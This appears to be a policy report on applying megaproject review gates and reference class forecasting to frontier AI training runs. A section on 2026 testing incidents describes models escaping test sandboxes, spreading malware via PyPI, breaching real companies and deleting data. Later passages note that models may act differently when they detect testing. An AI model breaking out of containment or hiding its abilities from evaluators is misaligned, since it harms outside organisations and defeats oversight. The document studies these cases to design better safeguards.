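| Computing contract | The planned scale; the company's record | Little before signing, potentially billions afterwards | All of it, but only if the company does not get chips elsewhere |
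| Start of pretraining | Results from small models; forecast loss; security and testing plans | Delay; the chips can do other work | All harm from this model |
| Checkpoints during training | Actual loss; abilities of saved copies | The money spent so far, if the run never resumes | Nearly all, except theft of saved copies and accidents in testing |
| First internal use | Tests without tools; the quality of the test environment | Up to the full $225 million, plus the model's help with research | Harm from internal use and from release |
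| External release | Full test results; experience of internal use | Income from customers; the company can still use the model itself | Harm by or to outside users, but nothing that has already happened |

The signing of the computing contract is mainly a chance to ask whether the company could still pay its bills if a later reviewer delayed a release. It is a poor time to judge a particular model, because the same chips could train a harmless one. The start of pretraining is the last point at which stopping wastes almost none of the run's budget.

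Reviews during the run have to be quick. A run of 112 million chip-hours over seven months needs about 22,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving them idle for a week would cost $7.4 million, or about 3 percent of the cost of the run. Leaving them idle for 163 days, the average length of Norway's QA2 reviews, would cost about $170 million. The company could use the chips for other work in the meantime, but it would still be better for reviewers to work while training continues and halt it only if they find a problem.

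The commercial case for continuing also gets stronger at each gate. Halfway through pretraining, the company needs to spend only about another $112 million to get a model that would have cost $225 million at the start, so even a company that ignores sunk costs has more reason to continue. This is a good reason to agree before the run starts on the conditions for stopping it.

### Reviewing a model that does not exist yet

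The main objection to a go/no-go review before training is that nobody can know a model's abilities until it exists. Even an accurate forecast of its loss is a weak guide to those abilities. A reviewer would mostly be guessing, and might approve everything or block harmless runs.

Industrial reviewers deal with this kind of ignorance by asking for less at the start. DOE requires only a rough cost range at CD-0 and doesn't hold a project to a figure until CD-2. Before pretraining, a reviewer can examine what already exists, such as the company's protections against model theft, its test schedule and the results that would make it stop the run. The reviewer can then approve just part of the run, such as the first 10^25 operations, which would cost about $22.5 million, and ask for test results before approving more.

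Checkpoints then supply some of the missing evidence. A copy saved during pretraining has not yet learned to follow instructions or carry out long tasks, so tests on it may understate what the finished model will be able to do. Testers can first give the copy a short version of the training that follows pretraining, but this adds time, and the tests may still miss abilities that the full training would bring out. If training continues during the tests, the results will describe a slightly older version of the model. The end of pretraining should have its own checkpoint, because the reinforcement learning that follows can change the model's abilities quickly.

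The objection is therefore strong against relying on a single decisive review before training, but much weaker against a light review that approves the first stage and leaves harder questions for the checkpoints.

### The 2026 testing incidents

Several incidents in 2026 show that a model can cause harm before its release review. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic found a fourth case in August.

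All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner had left a connection open. The testers had also left out the safeguards that accompany released models, to measure what the models could do without them.

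Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python packages. Fifteen outside systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The fourth case, in January, involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6.

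These exercises were part of Anthropic's regular pre-release testing, so a release gate could not have prevented the harm. For this kind of accident, the models were probably more dangerous in testing than they would have been after release. Anthropic later tried its safeguards on records of the incidents, and the ones it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three original cases.

The incidents also show how little a release reviewer might have known. Anthropic's usual pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the other three incidents for about three months. The original search found six harmful runs among the 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing a harmful one.

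Anthropic needed time to understand the incidents even after finding them. In July it considered them closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models' behaviour, since the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. By September it had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. It then concluded that the models had acted recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. A reviewer with only a week to decide might well have accepted the first explanation.

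A gate at first internal use would have come early enough, but only if the reviewers had examined the test environment as well as the model, including whether the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic says that checking every internet connection beforehand and monitoring the tests live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. One of the four models was an early checkpoint, so these checks also need to happen before any test that gives a checkpoint access to tools.

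Sealing the environment would not prevent every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. In tests like that one, reviewers would also need to check what the model has permission to do and who can cut it off.

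Release still needs its own gate because it exposes the model to far more people, some of whom will try to misuse it, and because a company cannot recall published weights. But a company with only a release gate leaves some of its riskiest work unreviewed.

### Computing thresholds as triggers

Reviewing every model a company trains would be impractical, so regulators need a way to choose which ones to review. DOE uses cost, with different requirements for projects above $50 million, $300 million and $1 billion. AI laws use the number of operations performed in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, while California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26.

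A computing threshold is useful because a company knows roughly how much computing it plans to use before it knows what the model will be able to do. A seven-month run of 10^26 operations at a steady pace would pass the EU threshold after three weeks but reach California's only at the end. A trigger based on completed operations could therefore come far too late. Both laws partly avoid this problem. The EU requires companies to notify regulators within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, and California counts the computing a developer intends to use.

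Later training makes these thresholds less reliable. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its total, but a model that has already crossed the threshold can gain important new abilities without crossing another. If a company used 5 percent more computing to teach a finished model to carry out long cyberattacks, the earlier review would be out of date even though the total had hardly changed.

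More efficient methods cause the opposite problem, in which a capable model never reaches the threshold. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, after two years developers could match a 10^26-operation model with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. This may already be happening, since some of the record-setting Claude models of 2026 stayed below 10^26 operations, according to the Radar Digital report cited earlier. A threshold has to fall over time to keep covering models of the same ability, but a lower threshold also covers more harmless models.

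A computing threshold is therefore most useful for triggering the first, light review. Better triggers for later reviews would be a jump in test scores, a substantial round of further training, or a decision to give the model new tools. These are harder to define in law and easier for a company to dispute, which is a good reason to keep the computing threshold as a backstop.

### When companies and laws require an assessment

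Some companies have used the amount of computing to decide when to test a model during training. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's 2024 policy used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated later training, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for a sixfold increase or three months. All three companies have since revised their policies, so these intervals are examples and may not be current commitments.

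The choice of interval greatly affects how long a model trains between tests. Suppose that the first test in a seven-month run comes at 10^25 operations, on about day 21, and that algorithms do not change during the run. With tests at every doubling of operations, the next ones would come on about days 42, 84 and 168. With tests at every fourfold increase, there would be just one more, on about day 84, and the model would then train for four months before the final tests.

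Existing rules focus on release. California requires a large developer to publish a report, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give regulators a safety report before they put a model on the market. Neither requires a company to get outside approval before it starts training.

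California covers internal use only through summaries of risk assessments, which large developers send to the state every three months by default. Anthropic's harmful test runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. A quarterly summary could help the state notice a pattern, but it would usually arrive long after such a test had ended.

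## Forecasting from the outcomes of similar projects

Reviewers at every gate need forecasts of what a training run will cost, when it will finish, what the model will be able to do and what damage it might cause. Sponsors usually make these forecasts from their own plans. The outside view starts instead from how similar projects turned out. Reference class forecasting is a procedure for applying this view to the spread of outcomes among comparable completed projects.

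The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this way of forecasting in 1979. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story about a team that was writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. The expert, who had not thought to use this knowledge before, recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

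### The three steps

In Flyvbjerg's procedure, the forecaster first chooses a class of past projects broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough for the projects to be comparable. The forecaster then works out how outcomes in that class were distributed and finds where the new project falls in the distribution.

Suppose an AI company estimates the cost of a future run at $1 billion, and a reviewer finds ten comparable past runs. Their cost overruns were 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60, 90 and 180 percent. The median is 25 percent, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, so the P50 budget is $1.25 billion. Eight of the ten runs overran by 60 percent or less, so the P80 budget is $1.6 billion. The reviewer doesn't have to predict what will go wrong with the new run, because the past overruns include the effects of whatever went wrong in those runs.

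### Long tails

The mean overrun in this example is 45 percent, compared with a median of 25 percent. A single run that overran by 180 percent accounts for half of the difference. Without it, the mean would be 30 percent and the median 20 percent. A distribution like this has a long tail, which means that a few outcomes are far worse than the typical one.

The right figure depends on how many projects the decision maker is responsible for. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, recommend the mean for someone with a large portfolio, since overruns on some projects will balance savings on others. Someone with only one or a few projects can't rely on this balancing, and often chooses P80 or higher.

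Even a P80 budget does not indicate how bad the remaining 20 percent of cases could be. In the example, those two runs would have cost $1.9 billion and $2.8 billion. The new run could also turn out worse than the worst past case. If it is drawn from the same distribution as the other ten, the chance of that is one in eleven.

Standard deviations hide this problem. The ten overruns have a standard deviation of about 52 points. A bell curve with that spread and a mean of 45 would give the new run roughly a 20 percent chance of costing less than its estimate, even though none of the ten did. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors therefore prefer to show decision makers the whole distribution.

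Cost overruns on real projects have long tails too. The figures below compare final costs with the estimate in the full business case, before any allowance for risk. They come from the UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which the consultancy Oxford Global Projects prepared from a database that grew out of Flyvbjerg's.

| Project type | Projects | Median overrun | Mean overrun | 80th percentile |
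|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 977 | 16% | 22% | 47% |
| Rail | 355 | 19% | 30% | 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 117 | 20% | 28% | 62% |
| Buildings | 149 | 13% | 44% | 84% |
| Information technology | 5,303 | 0% | 42% | 50% |

The typical IT project cost what its planners expected, but the average overrun was 42 percent. The averages exclude the most extreme 5 percent of projects at each end, so the averages for all projects are probably higher. The consultants found that as projects moved from early business cases to the final one, the risk of a very large overrun fell much more than the typical overrun did. A reviewer at an early gate should therefore raise the upper end of the forecast more than the middle.

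### Results in Britain

Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for major government projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 large British transport projects approved after that date with 68 American ones whose planners used Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a range of costs from assumptions about the project's parts.

| | Britain | United States |
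|---|---|---|
| Projects | 39 | 68 |
| Promised share within budget | 50% | 70% |
| Actual share within budget | 62% | 53% |
| Mean overrun | 5% | 8% |
| Median overrun | −5% | 0% |
| Largest overrun | 176% | 127% |

The mean British overrun fell from 38 percent before the change to 5 percent after it, but the two figures come from different studies. The earlier figure is from a study of 50 large public projects that the Treasury commissioned in 2002. Park could not go back to the original records because British departments discard them after about six years, so some of the fall could reflect a different mix of projects. Some of it also comes from bigger budgets, since the British estimates now include the uplift, the percentage that forecasters add based on past overruns. Norway's lower overruns had a similar explanation.

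Park's data also leave out cancelled projects and any cost growth before the design was complete. The 62 percent is 24 of 39 projects. If officials had cancelled six others because their costs were rising, counting them would lower the share to 24 of 45, or 53 percent. Leaving out the earlier cost growth probably matters more, because Park notes that much of the growth happens during planning.

The comparison with America is better evidence, because Park collected both sets of data in similar ways. To make the comparison fairer, Park raised the British estimates to the American confidence level, P70. British projects then came in 5 percent under their estimates on average, and American ones 8 percent over. The gap is statistically significant for all projects together (p = 0.03) but not for roads alone (p = 0.09), and other differences between the two countries could explain part of the gap.

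British outcomes were also more scattered. The root-mean-square error, used earlier for Norwegian roads, is about 36 percent for the adjusted British estimates and 28 percent for the American ones. So the method seems to have removed much of the bias from British budgets, but British planners were no better at telling which projects would go wrong, a weakness Norway's forecasts shared.

### Bias or honest error

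Flyvbjerg and his co-authors think that bias is the root cause of overruns. They argue that if planners were making honest mistakes, overestimates should be about as common as underestimates, but 86 percent of the transport projects in their original data cost more than planned. They accept that changes of scope, difficult ground and bad weather raise costs. But planners know these things happen and underestimate them again and again. Some planners have also admitted to lying. In one interview from around 1990, a planner described repeatedly lowering cost figures and raising passenger forecasts to satisfy a local politician who wanted a federal grant.

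Two of their main critics, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, blame overruns mainly on scope changes and complexity, and would measure them from the contract price. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, argue that the evidence for the bias explanation rests on flawed methods. Flyvbjerg's side replies that the contract price is set too late to show whether the people who approved a project were well informed. It also points to one of Love's studies, in which 55 of 58 Australian projects exceeded even the contract price.

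The argument from the 86 percent is strong, but not quite as strong as it looks. When costs have a long tail, the most likely cost is lower than the median, so a planner who honestly reports it will be too low more than half the time. With a lognormal curve, a common long-tailed distribution, and the spreads that Flyvbjerg gives, about 60 percent of rail and road projects would overrun for this reason alone, and 67 percent of bridges and tunnels. This explains some of the imbalance, but both figures are well below 86 percent.

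Selection can also make forecasts too optimistic, even when everyone involved is honest and careful. Governments tend to approve the projects that look cheapest, and some of those look cheap only because their costs were underestimated. AI companies select in a similar way when they use small experiments to choose what to train at full scale. Suppose five designs are equally good, but each small experiment misjudges its design by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. The design that looks best will be overrated by about 12 points on average.

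Both sides are probably partly right, and Cantarelli and colleagues cite recent work that treats bias and error as joint causes. The distinction hardly matters for setting the size of an uplift, because past overruns include the effects of both. It matters more for deciding how far to trust the sponsor's estimate. A dishonest sponsor, unlike an honest one, may also look for ways around the method.

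### Gaming the uplift and spending the reserve

A sponsor who knows the uplift in advance can lower the estimate to offset it. If the reviewer always adds 60 percent and the sponsor wants an approved figure of $1 billion, the sponsor can submit $625 million. Projects with artificially low estimates will later join the reference class and raise the uplift, but sponsors can then lower their estimates again.

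According to Park, Kahneman thought the method could limit deliberate misrepresentation as well as optimism, provided an independent agency carried out the check, while Flyvbjerg expected it to achieve little where politics was the main cause of bad forecasts. Park takes the British results as support for Kahneman. The results are encouraging, but they don't show how much British sponsors had been misrepresenting before. Cantarelli and colleagues recommend having different people produce the estimate and apply the uplift, and rewarding accurate forecasts. A reviewer of training runs could also ask for the estimate that the company gave its own board, which would be harder to understate just to sway the reviewer.

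Generous budgets create a different problem, because project teams are more likely to spend money they have available. The median British project came in about 5 percent under budget, so teams don't always spend everything they have, but nobody knows what those projects would have cost with tighter budgets. Norway's practice of keeping the reserve out of the agency's own target is a sensible precaution.

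Large uplifts are also hard to get approved. Cantarelli and colleagues cite an estimate that rail projects need an extra 40 percent for a 50 percent chance of staying within budget, and 68 percent for a 90 percent chance. Few politicians will want to raise a $1 billion budget to $1.68 billion. They may settle for an extra 20 or 30 percent, which could be too little to cover the likely overrun but enough to encourage careless spending.

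The most detailed case against the method comes from Denmark. In *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, Themsen (2019) followed a programme to replace all the country's railway signals. Parliament approved 23.6 billion kroner in 2009 based on a reference class forecast. By about 2017, the managers expected to use the entire 4.3 billion kroner reserve, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than they had planned. Themsen concludes that no technique can remove bias from an estimate, because every estimate depends on the people and tools that produce it.

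One failure can't show that the method is inaccurate, because even a perfect P80 forecast is too low one time in five. Flyvbjerg's side makes the same reply about the Edinburgh tram, another project that went over its forecast, and adds that its planners had gone back to conventional estimates. The reply is correct, but for the same reason a single success proves very little. The Danish case is more useful as a warning about what to measure. Spending a reserve does not normally count as an overrun, so anyone looking only at cost figures would have missed much of what went wrong.

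### The balance of evidence

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found substantial evidence that reference class forecasting is more accurate than conventional estimates, but also enough contrary results to leave the question open. One author has published with Flyvbjerg and another with his critics, so the review is a reasonable place to look for a fair summary.

Much of the favourable evidence comes from single projects, or from applying the method to projects that had already finished. In a study of 420 Turkish public buildings, the method gave the best forecasts before design, but simple statistical models did better once a detailed design existed. Icelandic road planners had little to gain from it because their forecasts were already good. Another comparison found that it beat the alternatives only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Several studies got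 better results by starting with the reference class and then adjusting for known features of the particular project.

A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that forecasting from similar projects would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that turned out to be worthwhile. Overall, it would not have improved the portfolio's economic performance. A more pessimistic forecast leads a go/no-go reviewer to reject more projects, and whether that helps depends on which projects the reviewer rejects.

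Flyvbjerg thinks the outside view helps most with projects that are new to the organisation but use familiar technology, such as a city's first tram line. He concedes that a suitable class of past projects is harder to find when the technology is new, and that past cases may not predict an outcome more extreme than any of them. Both limits apply to frontier training runs, though they matter much less for forecasting cost than for forecasting harm.

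### Forecasting the cost and length of a run

The best reference class for a run's cost and schedule would be earlier runs by the same company that were about as large a step up from their predecessors. For each one, a reviewer would need the computing budget and finish date the company expected when pretraining began, and what actually happened. The class should include runs the company abandoned. In Kahneman's example, someone who counted only the teams that finished would have predicted seven to ten years and missed the 40 percent chance of never finishing.

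The UK government's consultants consider 20 to 30 similar projects enough for useful conclusions. A large AI company may have that many runs in its own records, especially if it counts medium-sized ones, but outsiders have only scattered examples. In those examples, failures are frequent but each one does little damage. When Meta trained OPT-175B over about two months, hardware failures forced engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, according to its 2022 paper. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, although more than 90 percent of that time still went to productive training.

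A disappointing model can cause a much longer delay. In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed the release of Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its API that July, saying that the newer GPT-4.1 performed as well or better in many respects at a much lower price. GPT-4.5 would not count as late on a schedule, but developers could use it for less than five months.

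These examples show that runs can go wrong in ways familiar from other large projects, but not how often. Companies have little reason to announce a run that failed before anyone outside had heard of it. A regulator could collect the missing data by requiring companies to file a short forecast before each large run and a report afterwards.

Until then, a reviewer could use a broader class of projects. Nobody has yet built a fusion power plant, so researchers who study fusion power have proposed using other projects of similar novelty and complexity. In the UK government's data, the median IT project finished on time and the project at the 80th percentile finished 58 percent late. For a seven-month training run, that gives an 80th-percentile duration of about eleven months. The 50 percent cost overrun at the 80th percentile would raise the budget of the $225 million run described earlier to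 about $338 million. Training is more automated than most IT projects, so these figures may well be too pessimistic, but they are a better starting point than assuming that everything will go to plan.

### Forecasting what a model will be able to do

Researchers have long used scaling trends, the regular improvement in models as developers add compute and data, to forecast the results of a training run. These forecasts can be very accurate for pretraining loss. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

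Before GPT-4's training finished, OpenAI also recorded forecasts of how well it would solve programming problems. It based them on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing, and sorted most of the problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. OpenAI had more trouble with a test called hindsight neglect, which checks whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they got larger, so anyone extending the trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would fail, but it reversed the trend.

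The earlier comparisons of Claude and OpenAI models showed that the link between loss and ability has since weakened, so accurate forecasts of loss are no longer much reason to trust forecasts of ability.

Reference class forecasting is one way to correct for this. A reviewer would collect the company's past forecasts of test scores and see how far each one missed. Suppose the company made forecasts for ten earlier models, and the actual scores minus the forecasts were −6, −4, −3, −1, 0, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 20 points. If the company forecasts that its next model will score 60 on a test of hacking skill, the reviewer's P50 is 61 and the P80 is 65. But if the model would need extra safeguards at 70, the reviewer should also note that one of the ten past misses was large enough to put the score above that threshold.

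Investors worry about a model turning out weaker than forecast, but a safety reviewer worries most about it turning out stronger. A company could overstate to investors how useful a model will be while understating its dangerous abilities to the reviewer. Averaging the company's forecast errors together could hide both problems, so the reviewer should keep separate records for useful and dangerous abilities.

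Some earlier models don't belong in this class. A reviewer can learn little from forecasts for a model that only had pretraining about one that will also go through months of reinforcement learning. The tests also need to stay the same, with the same tools and time limits, or the reviewer will mistake a change in the test for an error in the forecast. Companies often replace tests because models soon reach the top scores, so even a company that records all its forecasts may have few that are comparable.

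### Forecasting harm

Harm is the hardest of these outcomes to forecast because the worst kinds have never happened. But a record without disasters is still evidence, and the calculation behind the earlier accident figures for Norwegian projects shows how strong that evidence is.

Suppose that every release has the same probability *p* of causing a disaster, and that the releases are independent. The probability of *n* releases in a row without a disaster is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5 percent:

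(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the risk after 100 clean releases is about 3 percent per release. If the true risk were higher, a clean record would have been less than 5 percent likely. We can't conclude from the record, at the same confidence level, that the risk is any lower.

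The true risk could be far below the 3 percent upper bound, but a company would need some other kind of evidence to show this. Showing a risk below one in a thousand from the record alone would take about 3,000 releases without harm. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. Even if all of them were released without harm, the upper bound would be just under 10 percent. Risk also accumulates, so at 3 percent per release, ten releases would have about a 26 percent chance of causing at least one disaster.

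The rule's assumptions mostly make its upper bound too low. Models from the same company share methods and training data, so 20 of them may provide much less evidence than 20 independent cases. The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed a disaster. That assumption is reasonable for an explosion, but Anthropic's January incident went undetected for about seven months. If reviewers would have noticed only half of the harmful cases, 100 clean releases would count as about 50, and the upper bound would double to about 6 percent.

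Smaller incidents happen often enough to be counted. Six test runs in Anthropic's original search were harmful, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company running 10,000 similar tests would have about a 35 percent chance of at least one harmful run. This is a proper reference class forecast, but it applies only to tests with similar models and flaws in the environment.

Estimating the risk of a catastrophe from small incidents requires an assumption about how many small incidents occur for each large one, and no frontier AI company has the record to support such a figure. Small incidents are more useful for showing how safeguards fail. Reviewers can discover a missing check on internet access by studying six harmful runs, but they can learn almost nothing about which safeguards worked from 30 releases without a disaster.

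Long tails also make the averages unreliable. In the ten-run example, the worst run accounted for 40 percent of the total overrun. A single harmful event could outweigh all the other harm on record, so an average taken before it happened would be far too low.

### How fast change shrinks the reference class

Megaproject researchers can use old data because cost forecasts did not become more accurate over the seven decades of Flyvbjerg's records. For example, a railway from the 1980s can help predict the cost overrun on a new one.

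Past AI models become outdated as comparisons much faster than past megaprojects do. A model from two years ago may have had less reinforcement learning, fewer tools and much less freedom to act on its own. Its clean record is good evidence about models that only answer questions, but weak evidence about agents that work for hours on the internet. A reviewer who includes it gets a larger reference class and a lower upper bound on risk, but that bound partly describes a different kind of system.

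One compromise is to give older cases less weight. Suppose there have been 30 clean releases, and the reviewer counts the ten most recent in full, the ten before them as half a case each and the ten oldest as a quarter each. The record then counts as 17.5 cases, and the upper bound on risk rises from just under 10 percent to about 16 percent. If only the ten most recent are comparable, the bound is about 26 percent. The weights are a matter of judgment, so the reviewer should choose them before looking at the results and show how much the bound changes under other weights.

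Forecasts of hardware failures and schedule slips probably carry over fairly well from one generation of models to the next, because companies still train on large clusters of chips that break down in similar ways. Forecasts of ability carry over less well and need rechecking whenever the training method changes. A clean safety record carries over least, because a new ability can create a kind of harm that no earlier model could have caused. For example, even a thousand clean releases of models that could not break into a computer network would be almost no evidence that the first model able to do so is safe.

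## How much evidence a run must show to pass

Reviewers can't use a forecast to decide whether a project passes a gate until someone has decided how good the forecast has to be. Norway's parliament does this for cost by setting budgets slightly below P85. NASA sets a single standard for cost and schedule together.

### NASA's joint confidence level

The joint confidence level is the estimated chance that a project will finish both within its budget and by its promised date. Under a 2009 policy, NASA normally requires 70 percent before it commits to building a large spacecraft. The project team schedules all the work, attaches costs, and adds ranges for uncertain figures and a list of things that could go wrong. A computer then simulates the project thousands of times. If 7,000 of 10,000 simulated projects cost at most $1 billion and finish by June 2030, that budget and date have a joint confidence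 level of 70 percent.

If cost and schedule were unrelated, a project with a 70 percent chance of meeting each target would have only a 49 percent chance of meeting both. It would need about an 84 percent chance on each to have a 70 percent chance of meeting both. Late projects usually cost more too, so the real chance of meeting both is between 49 and 70 percent, and the chance needed on each is between 70 and about 84 percent. NASA can fund the project team at a lower confidence level, normally at least 50 percent, and keep the rest in reserve, much as Norway does.

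NASA's inspector general audited the policy in 2015 and concluded that it was useful but could not by itself fix the usual causes of overruns, such as unstable funding and optimism about technical difficulty. In 2019 GAO found that NASA's major projects had collectively exceeded their baseline development costs by 27.6 percent, and that launch delays averaged about 13 months. A few very large projects caused much of the overrun, and one of them, the James Webb Space Telescope, predated the policy. Neither audit had a comparison group, so they can't show how much worse the results would have been without the policy.

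A team that wants to reach 70 percent without asking for more money can leave out risks, narrow the ranges, or assume that costs vary independently. Suppose a spacecraft has 25 parts, each expected to cost $40 million with a standard deviation of $12 million. If the parts vary independently, low costs on some will offset high costs on others, and a budget of $1.031 billion gives 70 percent confidence on cost. If the parts tend to overrun together, with a correlation of 0.3, the same budget gives only about 57 percent. A reviewer who looked only at the reported 70 percent would not notice that it depended on assuming independence.

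Managers can also change what the baseline covers. NASA approved its Space Launch System rocket in 2014 at 70 percent joint confidence, with a development cost of $7.02 billion and a first launch by November 2018. The rocket flew four years late. GAO found in 2019 that NASA had moved $782 million of work to later missions without lowering the baseline to match. Costs had grown by about 15 percent against the old baseline, but by 29 percent against one that covered only the remaining work. A company could do the same with a safety standard by promising to test a model for ten dangerous abilities and later moving three of the tests to the next model.

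### Does evidence about overruns carry over to safety?

Even with honest estimates, a 70 percent standard lets 30 percent of projects miss their targets. That is tolerable when a miss only costs money, but not when it causes severe harm. A P85 budget allows a 15 percent chance of overrun. If each release had the same chance of causing a disaster, five releases would have about a 56 percent chance of causing at least one. Aircraft certification standards require that a catastrophic failure of a system be expected less than once in a billion flight hours.

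The tolerance for failure in megaprojects clearly does not carry over to AI training runs. It is less clear whether the other lesson from megaprojects, that outside review improves outcomes, carries over.

The optimism that affects a project's cost estimates can also affect its risk estimates, because the people who make them usually work for the same sponsor under the same deadlines. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, according to the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident. Working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

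Overruns can also be dangerous. BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico was about six weeks behind schedule when it blew out in 2010 and killed 11 workers. The presidential commission on the accident found that many of the decisions that raised the risk had also saved time. If better review produces realistic schedules, it may reduce the pressure to take such shortcuts.

Some direct evidence on harm also exists, though it comes from ordinary workplaces. Levine, Toffel and Johnson reported in 2012 that Californian workplaces chosen at random for a government safety inspection later had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than similar workplaces that inspectors had not visited. Random selection makes this better evidence of cause and effect than anything in the Norwegian record.

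The case against is also strong. Part of Norway's improvement came from budget reserves, which do not prevent injuries. Cost reviewers also learn from each finished project how wrong they were, while safety reviewers may work for years without seeing the outcome they are trying to prevent. California's inspectors could fine employers. They also dealt with hazards that injure people every year, such as unguarded machines, whereas reviewers of a new AI model have to look for failures nobody has seen before.

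Unlike a tunnel, an AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its own assessment, noting that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes. A review could be worse than none if managers trusted its certificate more than the evidence justified.

The finding about bias probably carries over best to AI training runs. A sponsor under pressure judges its own project poorly, whether it is estimating costs or deaths, and an outsider can correct some of that bias. The size of the benefit doesn't carry over, and neither does the forecasters' success in setting a good overall margin, which helps little in judging a particular run.

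### A rule for when to stop

One way to set a safety standard is to compare the cost of delaying a run with the harm the delay would prevent. Let *p* be the probability that the run leads to severe harm, *H* the size of that harm in dollars, *r* the share of the expected harm the delay would prevent, and *D* the cost of the delay.

If the run goes ahead, the expected loss is *pH*. If the reviewer stops it, the company pays *D*, but some of the risk remains, so the expected loss is *D* + (1 − *r*)*pH*. Stopping is better when

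*D* + (1 − *r*)*pH* < *pH*

which simplifies to

*p* × *r* × *H* > *D*

or *p* > *D* ÷ (*rH*).

With *D* at $200 million, *H* at $100 billion and *r* at one half, the run should stop if *p* is above 0.4 percent. At that level, only one run in 250 would have caused the harm, so most stops would be false stops, which halt a run that should have gone ahead. Many false stops are acceptable because a false pass, which lets through a run that should have been halted, costs far more. A record of clean releases can't show that the risk is this low, because the rule of three requires about 750 of them.

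| Assumption changed | Stop if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None (*D* = $200 million, *H* = $100 billion, *r* = 50%) | 0.4% |
| A stop prevents all the harm (*r* = 100%) | 0.2% |
| A rival will probably go ahead (*r* = 10%) | 2% |
| A rival will almost certainly go ahead (*r* = 1%) | 20% |
| The delay costs $2 billion | 4% |
| The harm would cost $1 trillion | 0.04% |

The result depends heavily on rivals. If another company is about to release an equally dangerous model, stopping one run prevents little harm, so the formula allows much more risk. But if two companies both reason this way, they can reach an outcome neither would choose. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. If one company stops alone, it prevents a tenth of that loss, or $100 million, at a cost of $200 million. If both stop, they prevent nine-tenths, or $900 million, at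 a cost of $400 million. Both would do better to stop together, even though each is right to continue when deciding alone. A reviewer with authority over both could use the higher value of *r*.

*D* and *H* also fall on different people. If a company expected to bear only 1 percent of the harm, its own threshold for stopping would be 40 percent instead of 0.4 percent. This is one reason not to let the company choose the figures by itself.

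The formula leaves out the benefits the public loses during a delay, such as earlier medical research. Adding $1 billion of lost benefits to the cost would raise the threshold to 2.4 percent. Those benefits are hard to estimate, and a sponsor has an incentive to exaggerate them, but counting them as zero would be wrong.

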